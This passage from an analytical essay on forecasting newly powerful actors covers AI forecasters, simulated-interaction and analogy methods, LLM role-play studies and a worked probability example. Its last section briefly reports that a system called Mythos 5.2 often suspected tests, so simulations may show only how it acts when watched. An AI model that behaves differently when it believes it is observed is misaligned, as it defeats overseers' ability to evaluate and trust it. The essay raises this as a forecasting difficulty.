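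Parity on such a test doesn't show that AI systems are good at foreseeing departures from the record. As in the 2022 tournament, a forecaster could do well on average by being accurate when little changes. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that there is much less evidence about how AI systems handle long-term or very unusual events. One system gave a 1% chance to a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres, and another gave it 2.2%. The blog's author thinks the question may lie outside the range where these systems are reliable. The two systems' agreement adds little confidence if they learned from similar data.

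AI systems can also make the opposite mistake and abandon the record too easily. In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2026) gave four models 150 yes-or-no questions about events in 2025, first without news and then with up to ten recent news extracts per question. The table shows the four models' average accuracy.

| Topic | Without news | With news |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 47% | 59% |
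| Sports | 52% | 59% |
| Politics | 67% | 68% |
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% |
| Technology | 68% | 58% |
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% |

News improved models' forecasts about finance and sports but made those about technology and entertainment considerably worse. One model correctly forecast that American tariffs on China would not be above 150% by the end of June, then changed its answer after reading headlines suggesting that such a rise was likely. Karkar and Chopra think models often gave too much weight to recent news and rumours. Paying attention to the latest news helped people forecast the invasion of Ukraine, but in the tariff case it led a model to predict a departure from the record that didn't happen.

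These results come from older models without search tools, and each topic had only 25 questions, so the small fall in geopolitics may be due to chance. But Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* makes a similar criticism of newer systems. It describes a case in which superforecasters correctly kept their forecast of American interest rates almost unchanged because the central bank had given no signal, whereas an AI that relies on market prices will change its forecast whenever the market moves. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion.

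Researchers could settle more of this by separating questions whose outcomes broke with the recent trend from the rest, then counting how many breaks each forecaster missed and how many it predicted that didn't happen. The Forecasting Research Institute planned to collect new superforecaster predictions in the autumn of 2026, which would let researchers compare people and AI systems on the same questions.

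## Which methods work without a usable record, and how to combine them

A forecaster who suspects a break still needs a way to predict what the actor will do next. Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher, compared several methods on real conflicts about which the forecasters had little record. They read a short description of an obscure or disguised conflict, then chose the most likely decision from a list.

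### Four methods for one dispute

One of the conflicts followed a gain in power. By 1975 Syria had dammed the Euphrates and begun to fill the reservoir. This reduced the flow into Iraq, which depended almost completely on the river for water. Iraq threatened to bomb the dam, and both countries massed troops on their border. Saudi Arabia then called them to talks. Syria released more water. The other possible outcomes were that Iraq would bomb the dam or declare war.

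*Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) describes how the first three methods worked. Students using only their own judgement read the description and picked an outcome. Game theorists, who study decisions in which each side's best choice depends on what the other does, received the same material by email. Green told them he was comparing forecasting methods and wanted to include game theory, but let them choose their approach.

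In a *simulated interaction*, other students acted out the dispute, and their decision was the forecast. Each read about one role before reading about the conflict, then met the other side and improvised until they reached a decision or ran out of time. In the water dispute, nine of the ten simulations ended with Syria releasing more water. Six of the eight game theorists predicted this, as did about half of the 35 students who used their own judgement.

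The fourth method is *structured analogies*. Green and Armstrong (2004) tested it on the same conflicts in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*. Experts list as many similar past conflicts as they can, rate how similar each one is, and match its outcome to one of the options. For the water dispute, an expert might list earlier quarrels over shared rivers and note how each ended. Someone else then works out the forecast from the ratings, which should make it harder for the expert to fit the answer to a hunch.

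### How accurate each method was

The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts in all eight conflicts, as reported in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005).

| Conflict | Guessing | Students' judgement | Game theorists | Simulated interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists occupy a museum to demand state support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
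| American football players demand 55% of revenue | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Appliance maker asks supermarkets to sell its goods | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Phone company tries to take over a smaller one | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Steel company's managers disagree about a new plant | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| Employee disputes the grading of her job | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq and Syria near war over water | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
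| Nurses strike over pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

Most people would not have expected this result. Green asked 77 academics, students and practitioners how accurate they thought the forecasts would be, and their median answers were 50% for game theorists and 40% for simulated interaction.

Simulations are even more accurate when a forecaster runs several and takes the most common result. That result was correct in seven of the eight conflicts, all except the artists' protest, while the game theorists' most common answer was correct in three.

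Structured analogies came between the two, with 45% accuracy in Green's *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts* (2003) and 46% in Green and Armstrong's paper. Experts who thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one were right 60% of the time. That is nearly as good as simulated interaction, but their conflicts may have been easier to match with analogies.

In *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, Green and Armstrong (2004) found that experts who simply gave their opinion were right 32% of the time, little better than chance, compared with 29% for novices. Experts with at least five years' experience did slightly worse than other experts. The paper also tested students who were asked to imagine 100 similar situations and estimate how often each decision would occur. They were right 33% of the time, the same as students who simply picked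 the most likely decision. So the first view's advice to compare more widely probably helps only if the forecaster finds real cases to compare.

### Why acting out both sides might help

A conflict is a series of moves and replies, and a forecaster who works through them in her head can go wrong at each one. If she predicts each of four moves correctly 80% of the time, she gets the whole series right only 41% of the time. Green and Armstrong note that people also tend to treat their best guess about one stage as certain when they think about the next. Players in a simulation don't have to predict the other side's replies, because other people play that side.

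Armstrong (2001), in *Role Playing*, tested whether forecasters need the replies or only need to know each side's position. In two of the conflicts, 48 pairs of people read the role descriptions and discussed the situation from the decision makers' perspective without acting it out. Their forecasts were almost identical to those of people who had not seen the roles.

Armstrong expects simulation to have the largest advantage after a large change. The players respond to the new situation, while an expert's experience comes from the old conditions. Analogies should have the same problem as experience, and Armstrong thinks they are not useful when the situation is new.

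An episode in New Zealand fits this argument. In 1999 the government split the country's largest electricity generator into three companies. Contact Energy, a competitor, had its executives play the new companies' managers. The executives behaved so differently in these roles from what they believed would happen that they ignored the exercise. A Contact manager later told Green that the exercise had "already foretold the future".

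Playing a role can also override a person's own values. Armstrong asked groups to act as the board of a drug company whose product medical scientists said should come off the market. None of the 83 groups withdrew it, and 76% chose to keep selling it and fight the regulators, as the real company had done. Of 71 people asked what they would do as individuals, 2% chose that option. This supports the second view, because a forecaster who knew only these people's personal values would have expected the opposite.

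However, Green's results are not a test of the claim about large changes, because most of the eight conflicts did not involve a party that had just become much stronger. The water dispute comes closest, and the game theorists also did well on it.

A simulation also depends on the organiser's briefing. If she describes an ambitious government as cautious, the players will probably reproduce her mistake. Armstrong recommends about ten sessions, half with each of two descriptions, and more if the results differ. A forecaster who is unsure of an actor's aims could write one briefing with modest aims and another with ambitious ones, and see how much the outcome depends on the actor's aims.

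### How far to trust these results

The sample is small, but simulated interaction was more accurate than the game theorists in all eight conflicts. If the methods were equally good, there would be only a 1 in 256 chance of that happening. But only one of the conflicts was between governments, so the 62% accuracy might not carry over to international crises.

Participants chose among three to six options, and in six of the eight conflicts the researchers wrote those options after the conflict had ended. Someone forecasting a live crisis has to write the options without knowing the outcome, and might leave it out. Armstrong suggests letting players decide freely when the options aren't obvious.

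Researchers may also pick conflicts because the outcome was surprising, which would make experts look worse than they are. Armstrong (2002) checked for this in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment* and found that simulation reduced errors by about as much in the easy cases as in the hard ones. The football dispute was also simulated before its outcome was known. Six of ten simulations in 1982 ended in a strike, and Armstrong predicted one in a newspaper more than two months before it began.

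Most of the players were students, who differ greatly from cabinet ministers. In the steel company's case, Green gave the chairman's role to natural leaders in eight of the groups. Five of those eight were correct, compared with five of the other nine, so having a natural leader in the role made no obvious difference. This is only slight reassurance that students can stand in for a head of government with a new weapon, because the students had nothing to lose.

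The comparison may be unfair to game theory. Of the 558 people Green contacted, 21 took part in the first study, and they spent an average of less than 40 minutes on each conflict. Green found no evidence that they had built formal models. The study therefore tests game theorists' own predictions, and a careful model might do better. Green also left the drug company case out of the later averages because only one side was present. Game theorists had predicted that case correctly 84% of the time, compared with 76% for role-playing.

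The most serious weakness is that nearly all the evidence comes from Green and Armstrong. Armstrong had argued for role-playing before Green's first study and supplied much of its data. He also told Green, with the editor's permission, that the journal would accept the paper if Green responded reasonably to the reviewers. Armstrong disclosed this and called for someone who favours game theory to repeat the work. In 2005 Green could still find no comparable research by anyone else.

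The closest to an independent replication is a 1991 study by Brief, Dukerich and Doran, which Armstrong describes. They repeated the drug company exercise, and again none of the boards withdrew the drug. Of 44 people who took the role alone and sent in a vote, 39% would have withdrawn it. This supports the idea that people decide differently when they interact, but the study covers one case and doesn't compare forecasting methods.

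Simulation probably also works less well when many parties are involved. Washington and Lee University has long run mock conventions to predict whom an American party will nominate for president. In the twelve cases where opinion polls were available for comparison, the conventions and the polls were each right eight times.

This is good evidence against relying on an expert's unaided opinion and moderate evidence for simulating a dispute between two parties, but it is weak evidence about newly powerful actors.

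### AI models as the players

With AI models, a forecaster could run hundreds of simulations in an afternoon. Recent tests give mixed results, and none repeats Green's comparison.

*FedSight AI* (Hou, Rao and colleagues, 2025) had AI agents play the members of the committee that sets American interest rates. The agents read economic data, debated and voted, and matched 93.75% of the decisions made at the 2023–2024 meetings. But the committee has a long public record and explains its reasoning, and the models may have learned of some decisions in training. The result is weak evidence that the method works for actors whose record no longer applies.

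Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, put six AI models through four crisis exercises that students had already played. The models chose the same action as the students 25% to 54% of the time in the first round. Agreement fell to between 16% and 33% in the second round, after the situation had developed. The models explained their choices mostly in terms of stability and cooperation, with little of the adversarial reasoning that a forecaster worried about an aggressive actor would want from players. The exercises had no real outcomes to compare with, so the students may not have been right either.

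Separating the players did not help language models in *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026), although it seems to be what makes human simulations work. The researchers asked three older models which groups would gain or lose from 153 AI policies. A single prompt covering every group scored 0.07 to 0.12 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than separate agents that each played one group. Letting the agents read each other's answers and revise their own changed the scores by at most 0.02. Examples of earlier policies and their effects usually helped, which is encouraging for structured analogies.

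Le and colleagues also tested what happened when one agent proposed an action to another. Without the proposal, agents took the action 5.8% of the time. A full persuasive pitch raised this to 35.5%, but listing the action as an option raised it to 40.5%. The outcome of such a simulation may therefore depend heavily on which options the organiser lists.

Giving a model a more detailed character may not help. In *Prompting for Policy* (2025), removing the descriptions of the experts GPT-4o was asked to imitate made no significant difference to its economic forecasts. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) finds that models play a role less reliably when they have to interpret other agents' signals, which would include bluffs and threats. It also warns that a simulation can match human results for the wrong reason.

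Newer models may be better players, but one model can make the same mistake in a hundred sessions, so those sessions are not independent forecasts. Until someone tests current models on conflicts that ended after their training, forecasters should use them to find possible outcomes cheaply and have people estimate how likely each one is.

### A forecast from start to finish

Suppose a state has just built its first nuclear weapons and has an old border dispute with a neighbour. A forecaster wants to estimate the chance that the state will seize land across the border in the next year. It did so in two of the past forty years, so its base rate before it had the weapons is 0.05 per year. All the figures in this example are invented.

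She first estimates *b*, the chance that the old rate no longer describes how the state treats this neighbour after the break. The weapons make retaliation less likely, but some earlier nuclear states changed little, so she sets *b* at 0.6.

She then estimates the chance of a seizure if the break does matter, using three methods:

1. For structured analogies, an expert lists five states that gained a similar advantage during a border dispute, and rates their similarity to this one at 9, 8, 6, 4 and 3 out of 10. The states rated 6 and 3 seized land within a year. Weighting the cases by similarity gives 9/30, or 0.3.
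2. For the interests model, she reuses the second view's estimate of a 40% chance that the state's inner reluctance, *k*, is too small to stop an attack, which gives 0.4.
3. For simulated interaction, she runs ten sessions with people playing the two governments. Five end in a seizure, which gives 0.5.

The average is 0.4. She combines it with the old rate, weighting each by the chance that it applies:

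(1 − b) × 0.05 + b × 0.4 = 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.26

The forecast is 26%, about five times the old rate, though the state will probably hold back. The forecast gives the old record some weight, as it should under the first view, but that record contributes only two of the 26 percentage points.

Equal weights are simpler, and nobody has measured how accurate these methods are for newly armed states. Green's results might justify giving the simulations more weight, but if the forecaster gave them half the weight and the other two methods a quarter each, the forecast would rise only to 27.5%. Agreement among the methods should not reassure her much, because she may have used the same beliefs about the state's aims in the model and in the players' briefings.

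### What moves the forecast

The forecast depends more on *b* than on the choice of method. The table's columns show the chance of a seizure if the break matters.

| Chance that the break matters (*b*) | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 12.5% | 15.5% | 18.5% |
| 0.6 | 20% | 26% | 32% |
| 0.9 | 27.5% | 36.5% | 45.5% |

With *b* at 0.6, the forecast ranges from 20% to 32%, depending on whether it relies on the analogies alone or the simulations alone. With the average of 0.4, raising *b* from 0.3 to 0.9 raises the forecast from 15.5% to 36.5%. Two forecasters who disagree should therefore first check whether they disagree about *b*.

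Once the state has had time to act, its conduct is evidence about *b*. The chance of a quiet year is 60% if the break matters and 95% if it doesn't, so a quiet year lowers *b* from 0.6 to 0.36/(0.36 + 0.38), or 0.49. The table continues the calculation.

| What the state has done since the gain | Chance that the break matters | Forecast for the next year |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 60% | 26% |
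| One quiet year | 49% | 22% |
| Two quiet years | 37% | 18% |
| Five quiet years | 13% | 10% |
| Seized land in the first year | 92% | 37% |

The table keeps the 0.4 fixed, although early observations should change it too. If the forecaster trusts the 0.4 about as much as five years of observations, one quiet year lowers the figure from 2/5 to 2/6, and the forecast falls to 19% instead of 22%. A seizure in that year would instead raise the figure to 3/6 and the forecast to 47%.

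She should count only the years in which the state had a real opportunity to act, because only those years provide evidence of how it will behave. For example, if its missiles won't be ready until next year, a quiet first year should leave *b* near 0.6.

### Indicators written in advance

People are poor at making such updates as events unfold. Green and Armstrong cite research showing that people usually adjust their predictions too little in response to new information, and that experts are good at explaining away failed forecasts. Failed forecasts are easier to explain away when the actor's behavior is ambiguous, as with Russia's assassinations abroad before 2022.

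The forecaster can protect herself by writing down indicators in advance. Each needs a deadline, a description precise enough for someone else to judge whether it occurred, and two probabilities, one if the break matters and one if it doesn't. The table gives three indicators for the next six months and starts from the forecast of 26%.

| Indicator | Chance if the break matters | Chance if it doesn't | Forecast if it happens | Forecast if it doesn't happen |
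|---|---|---|---|---|
| The state moves bridging equipment to the border | 50% | 10% | 36% | 21% |
| It rejects arbitration of a kind it used to accept | 60% | 30% | 31% | 21% |
| Its leader gives a speech claiming the land | 90% | 80% | 27% | 20% |

The speech should barely change the forecast, though it would probably get the most news coverage. The leader would probably give one anyway, so six months without a speech would be more informative. The bridging equipment might justify a larger change than the table shows, since it also makes an attack easier and so affects the 0.4 as well as *b*.

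Writing down both probabilities also lets the forecaster check them against her original forecast. She expects to see the bridging equipment with a probability of 34%, and 34% of 36 plus 66% of 21 is about 26, the forecast she started with. Setting indicators in advance also partly answers the complaint about the treacherous turn, because the forecaster has to say what would lower her estimate.

A forecaster should not multiply the effects of several indicators as if they were independent. A government preparing to attack might move equipment and reject arbitration as part of one plan, so the second sign adds less evidence once she has seen the first. She should also redo the whole forecast after some events, such as a change of leader or another large gain in power.

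### Where the inputs are weakest

For a state, analogies are usually the weakest input, because few states have made a comparable gain and those few differ in many ways. Simulation works better for a dispute between two governments, but the players still need a good account of what the leaders want and how strong they think they are. In a simulation run before Russia invaded Ukraine, players who were told that Russia's leaders had an accurate view of the likely losses might have chosen not to invade.

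Analogies are usually better for a company, since researchers have studied many mergers. Its financial interests are also easier to estimate. Simulation is weaker, because a company that breaks a privacy promise faces millions of customers who never negotiate with it. It would work better for the company's negotiations with a regulator or a large supplier. *b* can also be hard to estimate, because competitors weaken gradually and new ones may appear, as TikTok did for Facebook.

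An AI system is the hardest case. No earlier system has had decisive power, so the analogies have to come from people, states or much weaker systems. To use an interests model, forecasters need to know the system's aims, which even its developers may not know. People playing the AI will bring human motives with them. Even the old base rate may come from a predecessor with different training.

Developers can at least put the actual system into the simulation, which nobody can do with a government. But if the system suspects a test, as Mythos 5.2 often did, the simulation may show only how it behaves when it thinks people are watching. A forecaster might then be able to say only that the chance of misconduct, if the break matters, is between 0.05 and 0.8. With *b* at 0.6 and an old rate of 0.05, her forecast would be anywhere from 5% to 50%, and she should report the whole range.
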